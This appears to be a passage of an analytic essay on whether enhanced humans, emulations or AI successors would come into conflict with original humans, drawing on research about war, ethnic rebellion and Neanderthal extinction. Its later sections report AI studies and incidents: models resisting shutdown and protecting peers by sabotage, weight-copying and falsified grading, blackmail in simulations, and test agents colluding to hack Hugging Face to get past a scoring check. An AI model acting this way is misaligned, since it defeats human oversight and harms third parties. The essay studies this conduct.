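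Whether moral regard protects humans depends on its form as well as its amount. Carlsmith notes that utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, could in theory recommend killing everyone to make room for minds that get more pleasure from the same matter. Adding up everyone's preferences could also fail to protect humans. If ten trillion emulations each gained 1 unit from taking human land, and ten billion humans each lost 500, the total gain would be twice the total loss. Carlsmith therefore also gives weight to boundaries around people's bodies, homes and property, within which others may not impose their own preferences even to improve things.

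But moral regard could also cause a conflict, because respect for boundaries has exceptions. Most people think it is right to enter a home to stop someone from torturing a child. Carlsmith agrees that preventing serious harm can justify crossing a boundary, and he expects the same question to arise about digital minds that people might abuse on their own computers. Successors who objected to every livestock farm on Earth would be nicer than Clippy in Carlsmith's sense, but also more likely to intervene by force than successors who cared only about themselves.

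Fear will subside only if humans and their successors each have moral regard for the other. Carlsmith thinks that peaceful AI systems with moral standing should have some influence over a society they share with humans, and that different values alone are not a good enough reason to exclude them. Applied consistently, that reason would exclude many humans too. He also suspects that humans and AI systems will have roughly comparable power for a period, during which treating the other side well would be in each side's own interest. A successor population with a secure place in society would have less to gain from a surprise attack and less reason to expect one.

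### Losing the instinct to kill, or the restraint

Chu expects successors to leave behind the human instinct to murder rivals. He also reports the opposite worry, that minds without our moral instincts could kill mercilessly, since humans would not be "one of us" to them. He doesn't explain why successors would lose the murderous instinct but keep the moral ones. He thinks love, justice and similar values exist largely to overcome our animal instincts. If so, successors without those instincts might have little use for the values.

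Successors that lost both the human inhibition against killing and emotions such as jealousy and wounded pride would have fewer emotional motives to kill. But a population that wanted land because it was useful would still have a motive to take it, and the inhibition might have been all that stopped it. If Eibl-Eibesfeldt was right, human soldiers have to overcome this inhibition, and removing it could make war easier even for minds with no taste for violence. His claim is old and broad, though, and doesn't cover how strong the inhibition is when the enemy is out of sight.

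Chu takes comfort from how people treat wild animals, which they once fought and now regard as precious. But people protect tigers as a species and decide for themselves how many there should be. Similar treatment by successors may be enough to save original humans from extermination, but it would not give weight to what those humans want.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make our successors care about humans. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Hughes and Bostrom (2007) replied in separate letters to the philosopher Nicholas Agar's review of the transhumanist literature. Bostrom observed that a posthuman could have superior intelligence and keen senses and still be morally corrupt. Hughes asked whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to "expunge all fellow-feeling for mere humans". Transhumanists generally defend people's right to alter their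 own brains, but Hughes accepted that keeping our descendants capable of solidarity would limit that right.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce. A private clinic might obey it, but the armies McIntosh describes would have a motive to break it and would be the hardest to inspect. An edit to one emulation could spread to millions of copies before anyone noticed. The limit might have to cover copying as well as editing, and successors could see that as a threat.

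The punishments behind the rule might not work either. Chu reports the concern that minds that can easily replicate may not value their own survival, whereas almost all law enforcement depends on the fear of death. If someone destroyed an emulation that had a stored backup, it would lose at most its experiences since the last copy. Police could still threaten its property, its computing time or the backup itself. But if it had also given up all concern for humans, only a threat to something it valued would hold it back.

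## What wars between human groups show

No successor population has yet lived beside original humans, so the only wars researchers can study are those between human groups. They have compared thousands of pairs of countries and hundreds of ethnic groups to see whether people fight more with those who resemble them or with those who don't. Resemblance may make conflict between countries more likely, but within a country, an ethnic group is more likely to rebel against a government unlike itself.

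### Countries with common ancestors

Spolaore and Wacziarg built their model of sandwiches and television to explain a pattern among 13,175 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001. They measure difference by genetic distance, which compares how common the variants of neutral genes are in two populations. Neutral genes change at random and don't affect survival. Differences in them build up at a fairly steady rate, so they show roughly how long ago two populations separated. Of the 42 populations in their source, the Danes and the English are closest, at 0.0021, and the Mbuti of central Africa and the people of Papua New Guinea are furthest apart, at 0.4573.

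In this account, genetic distance measures how long ago two populations separated, and the genes themselves have no influence on war. Populations that separated longer ago have had more time to develop different religions, ways of farming and tastes. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study in which genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 questions about life, family, religion and morals.

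One standard deviation of genetic distance, a common measure of how widely values are spread, is about 32 times the distance between the Danes and the English. Pairs of countries that were further apart by this amount were 23.84 percent less likely ever to have had a militarised conflict. Only 5.65 percent of pairs had such a conflict, so the chance falls to about 4.3 percent. These conflicts include shows of force in which nobody fired a shot. For full wars, with more than 1,000 deaths in battle, the same increase in distance lowers the chance by 20.57 percent, from 2.09 percent to about 1.7 percent.

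Geography explains most of the raw pattern, because neighbouring peoples tend to be related and also have borders to fight over. The reduction was 68.81 percent before Spolaore and Wacziarg allowed for borders, distance, seas and colonial history, and 23.84 percent afterwards. Migration also complicates the estimate, because it has changed how closely the populations of different countries are related. Most Australians, for example, now have European ancestors. When the two economists used the peoples who lived in each country in 1500 instead, the reduction rose to 36.79 percent. Wars after 1816 can't have affected those older genetic distances.

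These figures don't account for trade or democracy, which change from year to year. In a year-by-year analysis that includes democracy, one standard deviation of distance lowers the risk of conflict by 8.52 percent. A 2010 version of the paper, also by Spolaore and Wacziarg, gives 13.19 percent using distances from 1500. For 1953 to 2000, the reduction is 6.58 percent, and slightly less once trade is included. The effect is still statistically clear, but much smaller than the headline figure.

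Two democracies were also less likely to fight each other, an effect about as large as that of a one-standard-deviation change in genetic distance. Trade between two countries lowered their risk of conflict, while trade with other countries raised it, presumably because a country with many partners loses less by fighting one of them. This supports Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade will keep the peace between humans and AI systems, but it suggests that trade would work less well if those systems traded mainly with one another.

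Greater religious distance also made conflict between countries less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's prediction of a clash of civilisations. Linguistic distance had no effect once Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for genetic distance.

### What the genetic clock may be measuring

The pattern may come from contact rather than shared tastes. When Hanson discussed the finding on Overcoming Bias, he called it "sibling rivalry writ large" and wondered whether it would survive further scrutiny. A commenter replied that genetic distance indicates contact between nations better than distance on a map does, since mountains, deserts and seas can keep nearby nations apart. Peoples who have mixed for centuries have had more occasions to quarrel.

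The economists Spolaore and Wacziarg once took a similar view. In 2009 they explained the pattern by saying that related populations interact more and so develop more disputes over common issues. By 2013 they emphasised similar preferences over the same goods, and in 2016 they added the idea that rulers prefer to conquer people like their own. They supported these later explanations with evidence on natural resources and territorial changes, including decolonisation. But if contact is the main cause, the pattern gives Chu's argument little support, because successors who lived among humans would have plenty of contact with them whatever the successors wanted.

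Some of the less prominent results also fit the shared-tastes explanation poorly. Spolaore and Wacziarg separated disputes over territory from other disputes, such as attempts to change another country's government or policies, and found that genetic distance reduced the risk of both. A quarrel over who governs a country is more like a quarrel over the television than one over the sandwich, so their model predicts that genetic distance would reduce the risk less there, or even increase it. They don't give the sizes of the two effects, so the effect on territorial disputes could still be larger, as the model predicts.

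They also found some evidence that the effect reverses for countries that share a border, with genetically distant neighbours fighting more. They warn against reading much into this, because few pairs share a border. But most successors would start out as humans' neighbours, so this exception could matter more for them than the average effect. Among pairs that did come into conflict, genetic distance made no clear difference to how severe the conflict was or how many people it killed.

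The measure also represents South Africa poorly. Only 10 of the 275 pairs that fought full wars were in the most distant quarter of all pairs, and 7 of those 10 involved South Africa. In the data, South Africa is genetically far from Europe because most South Africans are of African descent, but a white elite made the decisions that led to those wars. Correcting this would strengthen the overall finding. The case also shows that the values of a whole population may matter less than those of the people who command its army, which would be true of successors as well.

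Another measure of cultural closeness gives the opposite result. In *Brave Old World*, D'Amato and Russo (2025) compared countries' folktales and found that conflict was less likely between countries that shared more of them. These countries were also more likely to trade, form alliances, vote alike at the United Nations and end any conflicts by negotiation. D'Amato and Russo think people with similar stories have similar expectations of one another, so their governments misjudge each other less often.

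Both results could be right. Common ancestry might lead two peoples to want similar things and so claim the same land, while common stories help them predict each other's actions. In that case the safest neighbours would want different things but understand each other well, which is close to Hanson's view. If our successors' values came from a very different way of life, they might not want our land, but they might also be hard to predict.

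### Rebellion against an unlike government

In *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, the economist Guarnieri (2023) studied conflict within countries by following 265 ethnic groups in 44 African countries from 1961 to 2017. For each year, she recorded whether each group was fighting to take over or change the central government, and how different its language was from those of the groups in power. She used language as a stand-in for culture as a whole, and counted two languages as close if they shared many branches of the language family tree.

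Guarnieri compares each group with itself over time. Comparing only different groups would be misleading, because a group unlike the government might also be poor or live in mountains that suit guerrillas. When power passes from one ethnic group to another, the distance between the government and other groups can change at once, even though everyone's language and homeland stay the same. Power changed hands this way in the Republic of the Congo in 1998, one of 138 such changes in the sample. Guarnieri also compares groups in the same country and year, so a coup that unsettled every group equally could not produce her result.

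One standard deviation more distance adds 8.6 percentage points to the chance that a group is fighting for power in a given year, nearly tripling the average of 4.8 percent. Most changes of government alter the distance by much less. In the American Economic Association's interview *The cultural roots of rebellion* (2025), Guarnieri says that the median change of government raises the chance of fighting by 39 percent of the average, or about 1.9 percentage points, for groups that become more distant. Her data count any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so many of these rebellions were far smaller than the wars between countries.

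A group that loses its government posts automatically becomes more distant from the government, and it may rebel just to get the posts back. When Guarnieri allows for this, the effect of distance falls to 5.5 points. Having a place in government lowers the chance of rebellion by 9.2 points, more than a standard deviation of distance adds. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's suggestion to give peaceful AI systems some influence.

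The timing suggests that distance is the cause. Groups that became more distant from the government had been no more rebellious than other groups before the change. They became more likely to fight after it, and stayed so for about three years. Groups that became closer to the government did not fight noticeably less.

Old hatreds could still have shaped both languages and present wars. To deal with this, Guarnieri used the spread of Bantu-speaking farmers from Cameroon, which began about 5,000 years ago, after a change in climate opened corridors through the rainforest. Peoples on the farmers' route often adopted their language and culture, while those off it usually didn't. She looked only at the language differences that this migration explains, in 17 countries. The effect of distance was even larger, at 15 to 20 points, although this estimate is based on only 95 ethnic groups.

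Guarnieri ran the same test on rebellions over territory. More distant groups were no more likely to fight for land, and in the 17 Bantu countries they were slightly less likely to. This is the best evidence for the distinction between rival and shared goods, because the two tests use the same groups, years and measure of difference, and differ only in what the groups fight over.

Guarnieri also asked what culturally different groups disagree about. In surveys of about 117,000 people in 28 African countries, people whose language was further from the government's were less satisfied with its policies. One reason is that governments tend to give more to their own group and to groups like it. But a group's distance from the government still raised the risk of rebellion, by a smaller amount, in countries that spent most of their budgets on public goods and distributed them fairly. Guarnieri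 concludes that groups fight over what sort of public goods the government should provide, as well as over who gets them.

Favouritism complicates the reassuring part of Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, which concerns rival goods. Clinics and jobs are rival goods, yet people fight more over them when another group controls the government that hands them out. If humans and successors lived under one government, different values could worsen disputes over electricity or land, because each side would expect the other to favour its own kind.

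### Diversity and polarisation

Studies that compare whole countries give a less clear answer. In 2003, Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin examined civil wars since 1945 and, in a passage that Spolaore and Wacziarg quote, rejected the common view that ethnic diversity is "a major and direct cause of civil violence". They thought that poverty, weak governments and rough terrain mattered more, because these make rebellion easier. *Ethnic diversity and conflict* considers the possibility that nearly homogeneous societies are more peaceful than others, but that among the others the amount of diversity hardly matters. If so, the arrival of a second population would matter more than how far its values later drifted.

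Part of the disagreement is about how to measure diversity. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested a theory that uses three measures. Fractionalisation is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. Polarisation also depends on how far apart the groups are, and is highest when a society consists of two large, distant blocs. If nᵢ is the share of people in group i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between groups i and j, the two measures are

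F = Σ nᵢ(1 − nᵢ) and P = Σ Σ nᵢ²nⱼdᵢⱼ.

The third measure, the Gini-Greenberg index, also uses distance but gives less weight to the size of each group. If the distance between any two groups is 1, the first two measures work out as follows.

| Society | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of equal size | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two groups, 90 and 10 percent | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Ten groups of equal size | 0.90 | 0.09 |

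Doubling the distance between groups doubles polarisation but leaves fractionalisation unchanged. In Esteban and colleagues' theory, fractionalisation drives conflict over private prizes such as oil, and polarisation drives conflict over public ones such as political power. They found that all three measures were related to conflict, even after accounting for the importance of public goods in each country. Like Spolaore and Wacziarg, they predict that distance makes conflict more likely when the prize is public. When the prize is private, they predict that distance has no effect, whereas Spolaore and Wacziarg predict that it makes peace more likely.

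Polarisation between original humans and their successors would be greatest if the successors were a single, united population equal in number to the humans. Ten kinds of successor with different values might be less dangerous. The theory of polarisation is about groups of people with similar individual abilities, so it may not hold if one emulation can do the work of a hundred people.

Arbatli, Ashraf and colleagues, in *Diversity and Conflict*, linked genetic diversity to more civil conflict. This is compatible with Spolaore and Wacziarg's result, which is about genetic distance between populations. Collins's *Does genetic diversity increase conflict?* explains that people often confuse distance with diversity, which is variation among the members of one population. Diversity within countries and closeness between them could both lead to conflict.

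Most groups live in peace with their governments despite their differences. In a review published the same year as their study, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray noted that ethnic or religious conflicts since the Second World War had involved only 14 percent of 709 ethnic groups worldwide.

The 2025 preprint *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* measured values more directly, using World Values Survey responses from more than 260,000 people in 95 countries. It compared groups defined by region, ethnicity, religion, education, income and social class, in 54,600 versions of the analysis. Large differences in values between regions were associated with a greater risk of civil conflict, more corruption and weaker democracy. Differences between ethnic, religious and economic groups were mostly not associated with these problems.

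The preprint's explanation is that people who live apart rarely have to work out their differences. This favours Hanson's advice to mix humans and robots over Chu's hope that distance will reduce tension. But civil wars could also cause the separation, since they drive people out of mixed areas. And a group with its own territory and local leaders can organise a rebellion more easily than a scattered minority, however different the minority's values are.

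### How well the distinction between goods explains the results

The distinction between rival and shared goods fits the broad pattern of wars. Countries mostly fight over rival goods, such as territory. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite figures showing that 27 percent of transfers of territory between 1816 and 1996 involved full military conflict, and 47 percent involved some violence. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* found that the presence of oil and its position relative to borders helped predict conflicts between countries after the Second World War. Rebels more often fight over who governs. Guarnieri classifies 66 percent of ethnic conflict in Africa as struggles for power and the rest as conflict over territory.

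Tastes for rival goods don't explain everything. If they did, countries with similar folktales would fight more than others, and genetic distance would not discourage disputes over governments and policies. Separatist wars are also puzzling. Guarnieri's source counts them as conflicts over territory, but many separatists want land mainly so that they can make their own laws. The groups least like the government should therefore have the most reason to leave, yet they were no more likely than other groups to fight for territory.

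A narrower explanation, that people rebel when those who make decisions for them are unlike them, seems to fit better. It accounts for Guarnieri's main result, including the calming effect of a place in government. It may also explain why the preprint found ethnic differences mostly harmless, since it compared groups with one another and not with their rulers. On this reading, successors' values would matter most if one population governed the other, and much less if each governed itself or both had a real share of power.

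### Neanderthals and other lost relatives

Chu mentions an older and more alarming precedent, the disappearance of other kinds of human as Homo sapiens spread. The best-known case is the Neanderthals of Europe and western Asia, who died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans settled in Europe.

There is little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. One Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a cut in a rib that was still healing when he died. In 2009 the anthropologist Steven Churchill and his colleagues shot stone points into pig carcasses with a crossbow, and concluded that a light thrown spear could have caused the wound. Modern humans are more likely than Neanderthals to have had such spears, but the skeleton's date is too uncertain to show that the two ever met there. Another Neanderthal, from Saint-Césaire in France, survived a blow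 to the head from something sharp, but nobody knows who struck the blow. A 2018 study of skulls by Judith Beier and her colleagues found that Neanderthals had about as many head injuries as the modern humans who came after them.

The lack of evidence for fighting between groups 40,000 years ago doesn't prove much, because raids by small bands would have left hardly any trace. The oldest widely accepted signs of such fighting come from a cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, which is less than 20,000 years old.

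Modern humans could also have replaced the Neanderthals without killing them. If modern humans had multiplied only 3 percent faster per generation, their numbers relative to Neanderthals would have grown about 370-fold in 5,000 years. Small differences in growth compound, as in Hardin's savings bank. Neanderthals were also few, and some groups were isolated and inbred. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that steady migration out of Africa could have led to the Neanderthals' replacement even if neither side had any advantage. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and his colleagues calculated that inbreeding and bad luck might have driven such a small population extinct without any competition. These models show what might have been enough, but they can't rule out that violence played a part.

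Modern humans also had children with Neanderthals. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa generally get 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and ancient genomes suggest that most of the mixing took place between about 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. One early European, known from a jawbone found in Romania, had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. Nobody can tell from the genes whether the parents were willing. But Hardin's definition of complete competitors requires that they don't interbreed, so the law Chu relies on doesn't strictly apply to modern humans and Neanderthals.

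Chu's claim is even less certain for other human relatives. Homo erectus seems to have died out on Java more than 100,000 years ago, before modern humans are known to have arrived there. The Denisovans left some of their DNA in people now living in Asia and Oceania. Homo floresiensis disappeared about 50,000 years ago, around the time modern humans reached its part of Indonesia, but there is no evidence that the two met.

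The Neanderthals' fate is therefore better evidence for peaceful displacement than for war. It shows that a population can disappear while close relatives fill its range, perhaps without anyone intending it. The case is most relevant to enhanced people, who could marry and have children with everyone else, and least relevant to AI systems. Nobody knows how far Neanderthals' values differed from those of modern humans, so we can't tell from their extinction whether such a difference helped or harmed them.

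### Why human wars are a limited guide

The human groups in these studies differ only modestly in what they want. In Guarnieri's surveys, one standard deviation of distance from the government raised dissatisfaction by 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 58. People disagreed about roads, schools and the economy. Humans and their successors could disagree about much larger changes, such as turning farmland into computing hardware or giving a thousand copies of one person a thousand votes.

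A trend within this narrow range may not continue outside it. If each standard deviation of genetic distance reduced the risk of conflict by another 23.84% of its original level, five standard deviations would put the risk below zero, which is impossible. The trend must therefore flatten or reverse at some distance, but no human data show where.

The average risk is misleading too, because most pairs of countries are too far apart to have much to fight about. In Europe, where armies could reach one another more easily, 71 of 291 pairs (24 percent) had a militarised conflict. Humans and successors who shared a planet would be more like a pair of European countries than a distant pair such as Bolivia and Nepal.

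Humans are also fairly equal in ability. A strong country may have far more guns than a weak one, but its people don't think a hundred times faster, and it can't double its population in a week. The comparison of countries mostly misses the greatest inequalities between human groups because it covers only conflicts between recognised states. It leaves out Britain's war against the Zulu in 1879 and Germany's campaign against the Herero, which began in 1904 and became a genocide. In both cases the attackers were genetically distant from their victims and far better armed, and they wanted their victims' land or obedience. Including such wars would probably weaken the finding that genetic distance protects against war. They also resemble the dangers of a powerful successor population more closely than most wars between European states do.

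All human groups need food, water and somewhere to live, whatever their religion or politics, so wars between them can't show what happens when two populations need different things. This limit on the comparison could favour Chu, because AI systems might have no use for farmland or drinking water. But they would still need energy and materials, and history has no example of a group that competed with its neighbours for electricity but not for food.

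## What present AI systems show about motives

Present AI systems run on electricity rather than food. Researchers can already observe how they behave, which nobody can do with enhanced people or emulations. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which learn to produce text by training on an enormous body of human writing. Companies also run these models as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. None of them governs itself or owns anything, so their behavior can't show whether a successor population would go to war. But researchers can use them to test some of the assumptions about motives in these arguments, such as Chu's idea that minds who want nothing humans want will leave humans alone.

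### Preferences between human and AI interests

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and a language model prefers x to y with probability

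P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If x is worth 1 on average, y is worth 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model picks x about 84 percent of the time.

No set of values would fit the answers of a model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The fit improved as models got larger, and the largest ones had less than a 1 percent chance of showing circular preferences like these. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training data. If that continued, AI systems from rival companies might form a fairly united population. According to the theory of polarisation, this would be more dangerous than many small groups with different values.

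Some of the preferences bear directly on conflict with humans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. But larger models mostly gave low ratings to outcomes in which AI systems gained power through physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models also gave low ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Bostrom would expect, but these ratings don't show that a model would resist such a change.

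The ranking of wellbeing depends on exchange rates that are easy to misread. Mazeika and colleagues assume that N units of a good are worth a ln N + b, and calculate how many units of one good are worth as much as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, b is higher for Japan by a ln 10, or about 2.3a.

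The strength of that preference depends on a, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If a were 1 and the variances were 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99 percent of the time. If a were 0.1, it would do so only 59 percent of the time, but the exchange rate would still be ten to one. A slight preference can therefore look like strong favouritism if the model hardly distinguishes between one death and ten. GPT-4o's apparent selfishness could also be a slight preference of this kind.

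Forced choices can also be unstable. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same thing. In the runs that recorded the order of the options, order alone decided a median of 40 percent of the items. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54, 66 and 70 percent of the time in three runs. Asking in both orders stops order from biasing the average, but it makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent.

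Żatuchin's data come from older models judging product descriptions and similar texts, so they don't refute what Mazeika and colleagues found about lives and power. Still, they are a reason not to treat a model's one-letter answer as a settled value. Even the largest models in *Utility Engineering* picked their highest-ranked option only slightly over 60 percent of the time when they could answer freely.

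### Whether models favour other AI systems

The experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). It adapted a method for studying hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, models chose between an item described by a person and the same item described by a language model.

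In a study by Laurito and colleagues, every model chose machine-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points where human judgements were available. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. The case for bias is weaker for scientific papers, because in an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60 percent of the time. These abstracts may simply have been better.

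Nobody told the models who had written which text. Yu (2025) pointed out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models' preference for AI-written text might therefore have little to do with recognising an AI author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were real and that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts. This makes poor human writing a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models recognised AI authorship.

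Żatuchin tested for something closer to kinship, namely whether each model especially liked its own writing. After adjusting for how much the judges as a whole liked each model's texts and how often each judge chose machine-written text, he found that models favored their own texts by only 1.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. A model liked its own texts more than any other judge did in only 4 of 15 cases. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points, but could easily have missed one below three.

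These models seem to share a taste in prose but no loyalty to one another. Humans could satisfy that taste by asking a model to write their advertisements. The taste could still harm people who didn't, because AI buyers would pass over them without disliking them. Salib and Goldstein rely on trade to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, and trade would protect humans less if AI systems kept ignoring their offers. Those humans would probably lose customers long before anyone used force.

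### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, found behaviour that looks more like loyalty. Toback (2026) describes the set-up in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*. Models worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain, and following an order would cause another AI agent to be shut down. The researchers told the models only about their past interactions with the other agent, and never asked them to protect it.

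All eight models protected the other agent in some way. Some introduced errors into their answers, some disabled the shutdown process, and some copied the other model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The highest rate was 99 percent. Models protected uncooperative agents too, but did more for cooperative ones. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another agent was present. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models pretended to grade the other agent honestly while they thought humans were watching, then altered its scores when they thought nobody was.

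If future AI systems behaved this way, humans could not safely rely on one system to police another, and AI systems could more easily treat themselves as one side in a dispute. But the motive is uncertain. The models may have learned loyalty from human writing, in which case they might be loyal to human colleagues too. One would need to know whether the same models would go as far to save a human from dismissal before calling the behaviour favouritism towards AI.

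### Harm without hostility

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published simulations of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model acts like a trusted employee who turns against the company. According to excerpts reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the study did at least some harm when something blocked their goals. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could lead to a person's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, but said it knew of no such case outside its experiments.

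In the blackmail scenario, the model could act to prevent something that was about to happen to it. This resembles the pre-emptive strike Annas and colleagues feared from ordinary humans. In both cases, the attacker needs only to expect a loss, not to hate the victim. The researchers created these situations to see what models would do, so the simulations don't show how often such situations would arise. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* places these results between models that protect their own preferences and models that protect one another. This order is useful for sorting the findings, but it doesn't show that a model that does one of these things will go on to do the next.

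A real case followed in July 2026, when agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

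The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 of these agents gave for joining. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or equipment that all the agents could use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
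| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scoring program for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. None of the labels describes hostility towards Hugging Face or towards humans. The absence of such labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found that the AI system doing the analysis often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically. It might therefore have missed some malice, but it is unlikely to have invented the interest in the scoring program, which also appears throughout the agents' messages to one another.

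Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but believed that the scoring program would check their method, so they attacked a company to learn how to get past the check. OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Goldstein worries that humans and AI might fight because they misjudge each other's strength, and this case suggests that AI systems could also misjudge whether they have anything to gain.

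Most of the agents recognized that they were not allowed to do this. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part, and another kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

This evidence counts against Chu's argument. The agents were trying to pass a test, which was of no value to Hugging Face, and they had no interest in the things its staff presumably cared about, such as their customers or salaries. The two sides had very different final aims, yet the agents attacked because they thought the company had something useful. The 66 agents that sought general access or equipment also fit the instrumental convergence thesis. Passing a single test is a satiable goal, but an agent with an impossible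 task was far from achieving it and had little to lose by trying anything.

It is less clear that different values caused the harm. A student who breaks into an office to find out how an exam will be marked has ordinary human wants but too little regard for the people whose office it is. Most of the agents could be said to lack that regard too. Giving AI systems more concern for Hugging Face's owners might have protected it, whereas human tastes would not have.

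### From test agents to a population of successors

The attack on Hugging Face involved no physical force, so it was not violent conflict. The agents were also not a population with settled values. Most ran for no more than a few days, and people had given them their tasks. A population that chose its own goals might not care about test scores. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

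A population of successors might also have more reason to be careful than the agents did. The agents had no property to lose and no future dealings with Hugging Face to protect, so the incentives that Salib and Goldstein propose could not restrain them. Successors who owned homes, computers or companies might hesitate to attack a trading partner. However, the agents depended on humans for every computer they ran on, whereas successors who controlled their own power supply would have less to fear from retaliation.

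The agents' ability to organise seems more likely to carry over. Within days they were assigning work, vetoing one another's plans and signing messages to prove who had sent them. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the rest, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack were copies of one research model, and one OpenAI researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Copies of a model can therefore act together quickly when they want the same result. It is unclear whether they would still do so while competing for scarce hardware, or whether they would side with other AI systems against humans without a common task.

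The values of present models also aren't fixed. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations that the training hadn't covered. For now, humans decide on such changes. If AI systems took over their own training, they might strengthen the restraint that a few agents showed at Hugging Face, or remove it because it got in the way of finishing tasks.

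## Four cases judged step by step

Humans can retrain a present AI system whose motives alarm them, but they could not retrain enhanced fellow citizens or settlers on the planets of another star. The same questions about disputes, resources, bargains, law and fear therefore have different answers for different successors. The four cases below start from assumptions made for the sake of analysis, and nobody knows which of them, if any, will come true.

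### An enhanced minority in one state

Suppose a tenth of a country's citizens carry heritable enhancements. They are healthier and more capable than other citizens and mostly marry one another. After three generations, they care more about achievement and less about equality. Everyone votes in the same elections, and both groups hold public office and serve in the police and the army.

The two groups would compete for good jobs, houses and university places, which both want for much the same reasons. Economic growth would not end the scarcity, because much of what people compete for is relative position. Only a tenth of people can have the best tenth of jobs. The groups would also disagree about questions that a country must settle with a single law, such as whether public health insurance pays for enhancement, whether schools may select by ability, and whether parents may enhance a child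 at all.

A bargain between enhanced and unenhanced people would probably hold. Enhanced children take about twenty years to grow up, so power would shift slowly, and every election would be a chance to renegotiate. Courts could enforce most deals. Fear and contempt depend on a clear line between the groups, and partial enhancement and mixed marriages would blur it.

Civil war therefore seems unlikely, though riots do not. The risk would grow with the difference in values, because the most dangerous disputes would be about laws and who makes them. The closest evidence comes from Guarnieri, who found that African ethnic groups rebelled more often against governments unlike themselves and less often when they had a place in government.

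So the answer depends on both groups continuing to hold office. If the enhanced came to fill nearly every senior post, as they might on merit alone, the other ninety percent would be governed by people unlike them and would be numerous enough to fight back. If the majority instead barred the enhanced from office, a small and very capable group would have a grievance.

### Emulations in an economy shared with humans

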